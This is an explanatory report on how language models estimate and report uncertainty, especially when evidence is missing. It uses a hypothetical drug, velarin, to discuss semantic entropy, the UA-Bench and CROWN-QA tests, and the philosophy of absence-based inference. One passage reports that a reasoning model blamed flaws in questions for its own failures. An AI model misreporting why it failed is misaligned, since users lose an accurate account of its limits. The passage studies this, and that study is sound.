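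On this definition, whether missing evidence counts as aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty depends on who is asking. An assistant that can only search cannot reduce its uncertainty about an untested drug, so the uncertainty is effectively aleatoric, but a research funder, who can pay for a trial, would call it epistemic. The funder needs to learn from the assistant that a trial is missing, and neither label includes that information.

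### Estimating the parts in a language model

In a language model, θ stands for the parameters. The formula needs a range of plausible parameter settings, and mutual information measures how much the resulting models' predictions differ. Researchers can approximate this for small networks by training five or ten of them, but *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that there is no practical way to estimate the mutual information for large language models. A deployed model has only one setting of its parameters, so there are no other models' predictions to compare with its own. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that applying the formula to a single model makes the epistemic term zero and assigns all the uncertainty to the aleatoric term, even when the real cause is missing knowledge.

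Training several models would help only partly. Ten models trained on the same corpus, with no evidence about velarin, might all infer from related drugs that it is safe, and their agreement would count as low epistemic uncertainty.

To get around this problem, Hou and colleagues varied the question instead of the model, generating clarified versions of a prompt and comparing the answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the mutual information then counts as aleatoric rather than epistemic, even though the formula is the same, because it reflects disagreement between interpretations of the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that calling this uncertainty aleatoric, or irreducible, is a contradiction in terms, because asking the user what they meant would reduce it.

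In 2024 Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues looked for places where a small model's prediction of the next word was uncertain but a much larger model's was confident. They treated the small model's uncertainty there as epistemic, or due to missing knowledge, and trained classifiers to recognise such places from its activations. The same year, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues repeated a candidate answer in the prompt and measured whether its probability rose. If a model has learned the capital of Britain, repeating "Paris" in the prompt barely raises the probability of that answer, but a model that hasn't learned it tends to copy the answer in the prompt.

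Both ideas work best when somebody knows the answer. If nobody has tested velarin in pregnancy, the larger model lacks the evidence too, and the comparison might make both models' uncertainty look inherent to the subject. Repetition might show that a model is easily swayed, but that could be because it has no evidence or because its evidence is evenly divided.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, compare the model with an ideal version of itself. If P* is the ideal distribution over the next token and P the actual one, the cross-entropy between them splits like this:

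total = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

The KL divergence measures how far the actual distribution is from the ideal one, and it counts as epistemic uncertainty. If the ideal model would give "yes" a probability of 90% and the actual model gives it 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic. Since nobody has an ideal model, Bakman and colleagues approximate it by giving the same model the best possible prompt. They designed the method for questions about a supplied document, where a better prompt can make a model read more carefully. It suits missing evidence less well because both versions have the same parameters. If a study was missing from the corpus, neither version was trained on it, so the gap between them may be small.

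Some papers have abandoned the two-way split. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous input, knowledge gaps and the randomness of generating text. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the old split too crude and trace uncertainty to the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the procedure that picks tokens. These schemes help engineers locate uncertainty within the model's operation, but they class both an untested drug and a published trial that the model failed to learn as knowledge gaps. Ou and colleagues also compared 21 estimation methods and found that larger models produced lower uncertainty estimates. A larger model may well know more, but it still has no trial evidence about a drug that nobody has tested.

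### Semantic entropy

Most methods in practical use estimate only the total. The best known is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024. A program has the model answer the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, using a second model to check whether each answer implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group, and "Rome" into another. If p(c) is the probability of group c,

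semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

A high value means that the model's answers differ in meaning, which often indicates that it is making them up. On the velarin question, a model that answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time scores 1 bit, whether the evidence is divided or absent. If it infers from related drugs that the answer is "no" and gives that answer every time, it scores 0.

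Several things besides ignorance can make a model's answers vary. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of 539 questions. One version had a single right answer, one had several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one was too vague to answer, so the right response was to ask what the user meant. They tested how well 16 methods singled out bad responses from five models, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

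Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer, 0.43 on questions with several, and 0.44 on a mix of vague and clear questions. Asking the model to state its confidence scored slightly higher on questions with one right answer, at 0.61, but only 0.26 on those with several. Every method did worse in both harder settings than on questions with one right answer. The test didn't include cases where evidence is missing from the literature, so it shows only that a single score can't distinguish the causes of uncertainty that were tested.

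*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to infer why a model is uncertain from the pattern of its answers. This may work when answers can differ in many ways, but yes-or-no answers have little pattern to interpret.

### Two states of ignorance with the same entropy

Semantic entropy also ignores answers that a model could have given but did not give in the sample. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by asking a model for whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial*. The model gives five answers, two of which differ only in capitalization. It might assign the five answers the probabilities in case A or those in case B.

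| Answer | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| George VI (two spellings) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Queen Elizabeth II | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Edward VIII | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| All answers outside the sample | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In case B, the model puts most of its probability on answers that the sample does not contain. But semantic entropy drops the last row and rescales the others to add up to 1. In both cases this gives 0.625 for George VI and 0.125 for each of the other three, so the entropy is identical. (The paper prints it as 2, but these probabilities give 1.55 bits.)

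The repair uses evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It allows a share of belief to go to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them, much as subjective logic sets aside a share for uncertainty. The method has these steps:

- It lists the possible meanings. Here there are five: George VI, Elizabeth II, some other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII, and anyone else.
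- It gives each sampled answer its original probability, without rescaling. The vague answer "Queen Elizabeth" supports the set of both Elizabeths.
- It gives the probability of all the unseen answers to the full set of five, because they could mean anything.
- It divides each set's share equally among its members and computes the entropy of the result.

In case A, the 0.20 for unseen answers adds 0.04 to each possibility, so George VI ends up with 0.54 and "anyone else" with 0.04. In case B, the 0.60 adds 0.12 to each, so George VI ends up with 0.37 and "anyone else" with 0.12. The evidential entropy is 1.83 bits in case A and 2.20 bits in case B, so it now reflects the greater ignorance in case B.

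Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compared their evidential measure with seven others on ten older models and four sets of questions. It predicted errors better than each of the others in a clear majority of the comparisons, though usually only slightly. For the two models they report in most detail, its AUROC ranged from 0.3 points below that of semantic entropy to 2.6 points above, on a 100-point scale. In one example where it helped, Falcon-40B attributed the fictional detective Sergeant Cuff to Charles Dickens in every sampled answer, though Wilkie Collins created him. Semantic entropy was therefore 0, but the unseen answers had a probability of 0.20, which raised the evidential measure to 0.47.

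Evidence theory also has separate measures for conflict among answers and for vagueness, meaning belief spread over a set. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tried several of them. If we apply one of each (Yager's for conflict, Dubois and Prade's for vagueness) to the Walton example, conflict falls from 0.70 bits in case A to 0.14 in case B, while vagueness rises from 0.56 to 1.44. A single entropy value doesn't show this difference. But the researchers chose the combined measure because it predicted wrong answers better than the separate ones. Since an answer can be wrong for either reason, a score that merges the two has an advantage in a test that only checks for errors.

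Even the separate measures would not solve the velarin problem. The probability of unseen answers measures how much of the model's output the sample missed, not how much evidence exists. On a yes-or-no question, a few samples usually cover both answers, so hardly any probability is left over and the evidential measure equals ordinary semantic entropy. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it overstates ignorance for long answers because any particular long text is improbable.

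### What models do with conflicting documents

Instead of analysing a model's probabilities, researchers can change the evidence in the prompt and observe how the answer changes. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, did this with two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They asked science, trivia and arithmetic questions with different passages attached, and had the models state their confidence. These are the results for science questions:

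| Passage in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo: confidence | Right | GPT-4o: confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supports the right answer | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Supports it, then contradicts half of its own sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Contradicts every supporting sentence | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Concerns a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

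(The paper's table labels both sets of science figures GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the second set appears to be GPT-4o's.)

The models were about as confident when a passage contradicted itself as when it fully supported the answer, even after Kim and colleagues added as many contradicting sentences as there were supporting ones. The confidence was partly justified, since the models were also right about as often in both cases. They probably recognised the true sentences from what they had learned in training. They would have no such knowledge about a new drug, so if twenty real trials of it disagreed, the same confidence would hide the conflict.

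The irrelevant passages are closer to what a search on velarin in pregnancy might return, with many papers on migraine and none on the question. On the science questions, confidence fell with these passages by 14 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6 in GPT-4o, although in principle they should not have changed it. When the passage came from a completely different field, confidence was closer to its level with no passage. A drop in confidence might therefore be a sign that documents are on the topic but do not address the question. However, GPT-4o's confidence fell almost as far when the passage was relevant but false.

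Newer models also tend to overlook conflicts in what they read. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers hid two contradictory statements in texts of about 1,000 words. Almost every answer gave one version without mentioning the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, but the models still missed a large majority of the conflicts when the researchers removed that instruction.

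Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models 5,781 sets of conflicting documents. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the right answer 44.3% of the time when the conflict came from a flawed step of reasoning, such as a misapplied clinical rule. GPT-5 did best when the conflict came from planted misinformation, with 61.5%. Models also relied too heavily on whichever document came first. When documents described different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries.

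Yet Llama's activations differed between conflicting and consistent documents, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern. As with the familiarity signal for names, the model contains the information, but its answer often doesn't reflect it. Neither this study nor the one with hidden statements includes a case where the documents contain no evidence.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) examines missing evidence. Its questions depend on a familiar term that a document defines in its own way, as a contract might define "business day". Models mostly followed the special definition when the prompt included it. When the prompt left it out, the confidence signals that the researchers tested gave little warning. This may be because a model can always fall back on the term's ordinary meaning, so nothing seems to be missing. The missing definition did exist, however, elsewhere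 in the document.

### Asking models why they cannot answer

A more direct approach is to ask the model why it is uncertain. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a test of more than 3,500 questions on general knowledge and mathematics. A model must answer each question or choose one of two labels. "Data uncertain" means the question is ambiguous or lacks information needed to answer it. "Model uncertain" means the question has a definite answer but is beyond the model's ability. The models had no search tools.

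The same questions count as "data uncertain" for every model, but the "model uncertain" questions vary because they are the answerable ones that a given model fails. Ren and colleagues compute an F1 score for each label. To score well on "model uncertain", a model must choose it for most of its failures and seldom for flawed questions, and a confident wrong answer counts as a miss.

They tested 18 models, some of them versions that reason at length before answering. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

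| Model | Knowledge: flawed questions | Knowledge: own limits | Mathematics: flawed questions | Mathematics: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

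On knowledge questions, every model in the table was better at identifying a flawed question than at recognising its own limits. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of all 18 models on these questions, 32.3%, but scored only 29.0 on recognising its own knowledge gaps. The pattern was less uniform in mathematics, where several models were better at recognising their own limits.

The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved slightly more mathematics problems than the non-reasoning version (80.0% compared with 78.9%), but its score for recognising its own limits was 0.0, down from 84.8, because it never correctly gave those limits as the reason for a failure. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning makes a model act as if a solution exists, so when it finds none, it reports a fault in the question. On knowledge questions, the score for recognising limits fell much less, from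 53.2 to 40.5. All 18 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Models confused their own limits with flaws in the question, and the errors went both ways. One question was which phrase someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that did not know it often called the question vague or unverifiable. When a word problem left out a necessary number, models introduced symbols for the unknown quantities and then said they could not answer because they were unable to work them out.

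Ren and colleagues tested two models on one set of questions and found that each abstained about as often when it had to give a reason as when it could abstain only by responding "I don't know". Deciding to abstain and explaining why therefore seem to be separate abilities, and the models seem to be worse at explaining.

Ren and colleagues improved the explanations by training models on 5,000 examples made from mathematics problems. They left some problems unchanged, made some far too hard and removed necessary information from others. A model earned 1 point for a right answer or the right label, 0 for choosing "model uncertain" on a problem it should have solved, and −1 for anything else. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for recognising its own limits rose from 23.3 to 53.5 in mathematics and from 7.6 to 20.7 on knowledge questions, which it had not practised. An 8-billion-parameter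 reasoning model's score rose from 18.7 to 60.8 in mathematics and from 35.6 to 54.1 on knowledge questions. Both models also became slightly more accurate.

By contrast, ordinary training on answerable problems cut the smaller model's score for spotting flawed mathematics problems from 68.6 to 21.4, while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Models trained only on answerable questions apparently learn to assume that every question has an answer.

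### A question that nobody has studied

Neither of UA-Bench's labels fits the question about velarin in pregnancy. "Data uncertain" combines ambiguous wording, missing information and questions with no objective answer, and the sensible response is often to ask the user for details. "Model uncertain" implies that a search or a better model would help. The velarin question is clear and has a definite answer, but neither the user nor any document can supply it.

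One example question in UA-Bench is what people who were born deaf hear when they think. Before training, a model declined to answer, citing a lack of data and "current studies", and chose "model uncertain". The test marks this as wrong because it treats the question as one about subjective experience, with no single answer. That may be fair here, but the test offers no way to report that studies are lacking.

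Some other tests sort unanswerable questions into more categories, including questions whose answer is unknown, but that category can include both questions nobody has investigated and questions scientists have studied for decades without settling, such as the origin of life. Kim and colleagues' questions without a passage don't isolate missing evidence either, because their answers are well-documented facts that a model may have learned in training.

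None of these tests isolates questions that nobody has studied. Polzak and colleagues come closest, in medicine, by using separate labels for insufficient data and an uncertain effect.

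## When does silence justify the answer no?

The absence of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that someone would have recorded the evidence if the claim were true. People often rightly reject claims on this basis. Someone who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States can dismiss the rumour if no newspaper has reported it, because newspapers would certainly report a war. A model whose corpus contains nothing about velarin and blood pressure in pregnancy may likewise answer "no" when asked whether the drug is harmful, because it has met no report of such harm. That inference is weaker, since medical journals may well contain nothing about a real side effect in a group that trials leave out.

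### What silence does to a probability

Let c be the record coverage of a possible harm, meaning the probability that the records would contain a report of it if it were real. Suppose also that nobody reports harms that do not exist. If velarin raises blood pressure, the probability of silence is 1 − c; if it does not, the probability is 1. Bayes' theorem then converts p, the probability of harm before anyone consults the records, into the probability after finding no report:

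P(harm given silence) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

For p = 0.5 this simplifies to (1 − c)/(2 − c).

| Record coverage c | Harm after silence, starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

At a coverage of 0.9, silence is strong evidence of safety, but at 0.1 it is hardly evidence at all. In the last column, the answer "no" is probably right at any coverage. But at a coverage of 0.1, silence adds only half a percentage point to the probability that "no" is right, and the rest comes from how drugs generally behave.

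If a report of harm would raise the probability of harm, silence must lower it, as an essay on the website Read the Sequences explains. The probability before looking is the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.9, there is a 45% chance of a report, which would make harm certain, and a 55% chance of silence, which would reduce the probability of harm to about 9%. The weighted average is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.09, or about 0.5, which is the starting probability.

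Coverage depends on five steps. Someone must have observed pregnant women who took velarin, noticed the harm and published it, the developers must have collected the paper, and the model must have learned from it. If each step has a 95% chance of success, c is 0.77, and silence lowers the probability of harm from 50% to 18%. If the chance that anyone observed pregnant women is only 10%, c falls to 0.08 and the probability of harm falls only to 48%, so one unlikely step can make silence nearly worthless as evidence.

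The formula applies to silence about harm, as when doctors write up a side effect if they see one and otherwise write nothing. Corpus silence is broader, because no text gives direct evidence for or against harm. If researchers publish reassuring trials as readily as alarming ones, this silence is equally likely whether or not velarin is harmful, so the probability of harm stays at 50%.

When companies publish selectively, complete silence can even be evidence of harm. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company ran a sound trial of velarin, and that it would publish 95% of reassuring results but only 40% of alarming ones. The probability of silence is then 80% if velarin is harmful and 52.5% if it is not, so silence raises the probability of harm from 50% to about 60%.

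### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied this kind of inference in several works, including *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He lists five conditions that together make the inference reliable enough to give us knowledge. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* illustrates these conditions with the rumour of war. The same conditions can be applied to a model.

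| Condition | A rumour of war | Velarin in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Some source reports on such matters | Newspapers do | Medical journals and trial registries do |
| The source reliably uncovers and publishes them | Yes | Doubtful, because few trials include pregnant women |
| Enough time has passed for a report | An hour may be enough | It may take years, and the corpus ends at a fixed date |
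| The person has met no report | The person can usually remember | A model may have met a report and not recall it |
| The person would have met any report | Yes, if the internet is working | Doubtful if the harm appears in only one obscure paper |

Goldberg separates knowledge from justified belief. To be justified, a person must be suitably sensitive to the social conditions that make these requirements likely to hold, such as the requirement that a source covers the topic. Someone who merely assumes this coverage can have a true belief that is unjustified.

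The paper on racial injustice shows how much a single newspaper's coverage can vary by topic. In its example, a white factory worker in 1980s Detroit hears that police keep stopping Black drivers without good reason, and rejects the claim because he thinks he would have read about it. The paper argues that prejudice makes news organisations less likely to uncover and publish such abuse, and that an unjust social structure makes the reports less likely to reach people like him. If he had read nothing about a baseball team moving to another state, though, he could safely infer that it hadn't moved. Medical literature can be similarly uneven, covering a drug's common side effects well but its effects in pregnancy hardly at all.

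In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. Goldberg replies that the decline had received relatively little news coverage. By contrast, anyone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can assume that it is still standing. Goldberg adds that inferring from silence depends on the facts being easy to observe and on competent reporters succeeding in publishing them.

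How easy a side effect is to notice matters a great deal. If velarin caused a rare and striking deformity, a few cases might alert doctors. If it raised the number of women who develop high blood pressure in pregnancy from 50 to 70 in every 1,000, a doctor who saw a few of them would have no reason to suspect the drug. To detect the increase, somebody would have to compare women who took velarin with similar women who did not.

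Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, generalize Goldberg's idea into a principle. A source has good coverage of a domain if, for a high proportion of claims in it, a person relying on the source has evidence for the claim exactly when the claim is true. In such a domain, lacking good evidence for a claim is itself good evidence against it. Because they frame the principle in terms of tracking facts, it also covers sources such as eyesight, which do not investigate or report anything, and is easy to extend to a training corpus.

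### When absent evidence is evidence

These arguments contradict the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the saying is false whenever someone has looked for evidence that would be more probable if the claim were true. If E is the evidence and H the claim, the condition is

P(E given H) > P(E given not H)

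One of his examples is a cabin in the snow. A lack of bear tracks is evidence that no bear has visited, because tracks are more likely after a visit. But if a friend at the cabin covers up every track, a lack of tracks is equally likely whether or not a bear came, so it is not evidence either way. Similarly, if a company never publishes its trials of velarin, whatever they find, the lack of published results is not evidence of what the trials found.

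The condition also fails if nobody looks. A person who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear has come. Stephens applies this to medicine, where a lack of evidence that a drug has harmful side effects is not even slight evidence that it has none if nobody has looked for them. His argument gives the direction in which silence should change a probability, but not the amount.

Failing to find evidence for a claim can count only very slightly against it. The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed this in 2009 using fossils of intermediate forms between species. Suppose an intermediate form certainly existed if two species share an ancestor, and had a 50% chance of existing otherwise. Suppose also that searchers have a 1% chance of finding a fossil of a form that existed. Finding one is twice as probable if the species share an ancestor (1% against 0.5%), but finding none is almost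 equally probable either way (99% against 99.5%). The missing fossil counts against shared ancestry, but so little that almost any other evidence would outweigh it.

### Trials too small to find an effect

In medicine, people sometimes mistake a weak search for a thorough one. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) criticise the habit of calling a trial "negative" when its result is not statistically significant. They cite a review of 71 such trials from the late 1970s, in which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

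One trial compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their margin of error allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

According to Altman and Bland, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the treatments differed by a worthwhile amount. At the usual threshold, a trial also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. A non-significant result was therefore about 95% likely either way, so it was no evidence that the treatments were equal. If the trial had had a 90% chance of detecting the difference, a non-significant result would have lowered the probability of a difference from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.95), or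 about 10%.

Small trials can also miss a real benefit. Only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had found a statistically significant effect on deaths, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction. Altman and Bland report that the lack of significance in most trials long delayed recognition of the benefit of streptokinase, one of these drugs. A model that counted 19 "negative" trials against 5 positive ones would make the same mistake.

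In "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" (August 1995), Altman and Bland advised anyone told that there is "no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all. Their examples of risks dismissed this way included the transmission of mad cow disease from cattle. Seven months later, the British government announced that the disease had probably infected people.

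### Open and closed worlds

Database designers have to choose what a missing entry means. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) described two conventions. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats any statement it cannot derive from the database as false. If an airline's database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, the program concludes that no such flight exists. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false, so the program can answer "no" only if the database contains or implies its negation.

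Reiter's example of a school shows why the closed-world assumption is attractive. The school has four teachers and three students, which makes twelve possible pairs, and the database lists the four in which the teacher teaches the student. Under the open-world assumption, a program cannot identify any teacher who does not teach a given student, because the database contains no negative facts. Someone would have to enter the other eight pairs as negatives, and in a large database the negatives would far outnumber the positives.

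The closed-world assumption avoids this work, but Reiter emphasises that it presumes total knowledge of the domain. It can also produce contradictions. Suppose a medical database records that either velarin or another drug raised a patient's blood pressure. A program using the assumption cannot derive that velarin was responsible, so it infers that velarin was not. It infers the same about the other drug, which contradicts the record.

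Large databases built from the web are never complete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a database that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland but omits her Russian and French citizenships. Under the closed-world assumption, which treats missing facts as false, a program would answer correctly that she was not Australian but wrongly that she was not French. Under the open-world assumption, it would answer "unknown" to both.

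The practical solution is to treat some parts of a database as closed and leave the rest open. An editor can mark the list of Nobel laureates in physics as complete, for instance, while the list of a scientist's hobbies stays open. (It is not even clear what a complete list of hobbies would contain.) Razniewski and colleagues measure how complete a part is by its recall:

recall = true facts in the database / all true facts of that kind

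If every fact of that kind is equally likely to be recorded, recall equals the coverage c in the Bayes formula. In practice, some facts are much more likely to be recorded than others.

### Testing models on complete and partial records

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CROWN-QA, a test of whether models can tell when silence justifies a "no". Each prompt contains a record and a question about something the record does not mention. The right answer is "no" if the record completely covers the subject of the question, and "unknown" otherwise.

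The main part has 5,000 synthetic items in 2,500 pairs, on subjects such as student records, legal rules and medical contraindications. The items in a pair have the same question and the same facts, and differ only in the coverage of the record. In one pair, the question is whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both items list the same three titles, but in one the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the answer is "no", and in the other they come from the "highlights digest", so the answer is "unknown".

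Half of the pairs compare a complete record with a partial one. The other half compare a complete record with one that is complete only for something narrower, such as the main track of a conference when the question covers all tracks. Some records are explicitly described as complete or partial, while for others this is only implied, as in the example.

Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B with seven prompts. The default prompt asked whether the absence justified a negative answer but didn't explain when it would. Other prompts stated the rule, and some of these also told the model to reason step by step or to check its first answer. The table shows three of the seven prompts. A model that always gives the same answer gets no pairs fully right, and one that guesses at random gets about 25% of them fully right.

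| Model and prompt | "No" from an incomplete record | "Unknown" from a complete record | Pairs fully right | Implicitly partial records recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, default | 37% | 22% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 28% | 4% | 68% | 16% |
| Qwen, rule and second check | 9% | 42% | 49% | 58% |
| Haiku, default | 41% | 12% | 48% | 13% |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 12% | 8% | 80% | 22% |
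| Haiku, rule and second check | 17% | 13% | 70% | 22% |
| Gemma, default | 76% | 1% | 23% | 0% |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 25% | 5% | 71% | 7% |
| Gemma, rule and second check | 52% | 2% | 47% | 0% |

By default, all three models were more likely to answer "no" from an incomplete record than "unknown" from a complete one. They wrongly answered "no" more often when the record was partial than when its scope was too narrow. Gemma answered "no" to both items in 98% of pairs with a partial record and 54% of pairs with a too-narrow one.

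A prompt that stated the rule and asked for reasoning clearly helped overall. With it, the models got 95% to 100% of pairs right when the record stated whether it was complete or partial. But they still rarely recognised records that were only implicitly partial, and the best rate across Min and colleagues' four main prompts was 28%. Qwen reached 58% with a second check, but it also answered "unknown" for 46% of the matching complete records, so it had mostly become more cautious. Other prompts also often reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

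Some prompts asked models to describe what the question covered and what the record covered before judging whether the record was complete enough. In the version without step-by-step reasoning, 45% to 72% of the wrong answers made their first mistake in describing the record. The models therefore seem to have more trouble inferring what a record covers than applying the rule once they know the coverage.

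The other part of CROWN-QA has 1,599 items based on real conference proceedings and drug labels. With the rule and reasoning, the models were right on 89% to 100% of complete title lists and 94% to 100% of lists that were complete for only one of two collections. On lists missing some titles, Qwen was right 67% of the time, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%.

The models did much better on drug labels, largely because the partial record was explicitly marked as incomplete. One question was whether the warnings section of the atropine label contained the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The partial record was the label's highlights, which carry a notice that they do not include all the information needed to use the drug. With the same prompt, the models correctly answered "unknown" for 85% to 100% of such highlights.

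All three models are small or mid-sized, so the leading models may do considerably better. The researchers set the right answers by construction and checked only a sample by hand, and human readers might disagree about how much an "update bulletin" implies. The two labels also don't capture degrees of coverage. A record that would list 95% of contraindications counts as incomplete, although its silence about a particular contraindication is good evidence that it does not exist.

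### How complete is a training corpus?

Answering from memory is harder than the task in CROWN-QA, because the model has no record in front of it and no heading such as "master index". It must infer how completely its corpus covers the subject of each question. A corpus might cover drug approvals almost completely but drug effects in pregnancy hardly at all, so neither an open-world nor a closed-world assumption suits the whole corpus.

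The corpus contains a good deal of information about publishing habits that could help a model interpret silence. Trial reports usually list common side effects, so if many reports on velarin never mention nausea, the drug probably causes little. But trials commonly exclude pregnant women, so the same reports offer no such reassurance about taking it during pregnancy. People have also had more chance to notice a harm if a drug was approved long ago or if many people take it.

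Researchers could roughly estimate coverage from past cases. They could list 40 harms in pregnancy that scientists eventually confirmed for other drugs, and count how many had appeared in the literature within five years of each drug's approval. If 4 had, the coverage for a drug approved five years ago would be about 0.1. The true figure would probably be lower, because the list cannot include harms that nobody has discovered.

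Razniewski and colleagues describe other ways to estimate completeness, such as comparing a list with a total given in a text or checking whether it has stopped growing. Another method uses the overlap between samples. Suppose one search finds 100 papers on velarin, an independent search finds 80, and 40 papers are in both. The first search found half of the papers that the second found, so it probably found about half of all papers on velarin, which suggests a total of about 200. But both searches would miss an unpublished trial, so the estimate covers only papers that such searches could find.

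A model can use an estimate of the coverage, c, instead of an exact value. If 0.9 and 0.1 seem equally likely, it can use their average, 0.5, as long as coverage does not depend on whether the harm is real. If the probability of harm starts at 50%, silence would then lower it to 33%, while treating the record as complete would lower it to zero.

Silence can also be much better evidence about whether a study exists than about what a drug does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has published a trial of velarin in pregnancy and, if so, an 80% chance that the model can recall it, whatever its result. If the model recalls no such trial, the probability that one exists falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. The probability that velarin raises blood pressure does not change, because the silence is equally likely whether or not it does. The model can reasonably answer "probably not" when asked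 whether anyone has published such a trial, but the silence gives it no reason to answer "no" when asked whether velarin raises blood pressure.

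## What do medical question-answering tests show?

A doctor asking about velarin in pregnancy needs to hear that there is probably no trial and that the risk is therefore unknown. Medical exams, the usual way to test language models in medicine, can't show whether a model would tell the doctor both things. Every exam question has an answer key, so examiners can only ask about things that somebody already knows. In MedQA, a widely used set based on the US medical licensing exam, each question has several options and exactly one is correct. An examiner couldn't write the velarin question in this form because no one knows which option would be correct.

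The prompts often discourage abstention as well. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reproduces an earlier prompt for Polish doctors' exams that told the model to choose the most probable option if it was unsure. Asking models to rate their confidence doesn't solve the problem. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave ratings from 0 to 100 on 2,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, but all the questions have known answers.

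Exam scores may not be a reliable guide even to ordinary medical work. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites a study by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases. The ranking of models could even reverse between the two.

### An organ that does not exist

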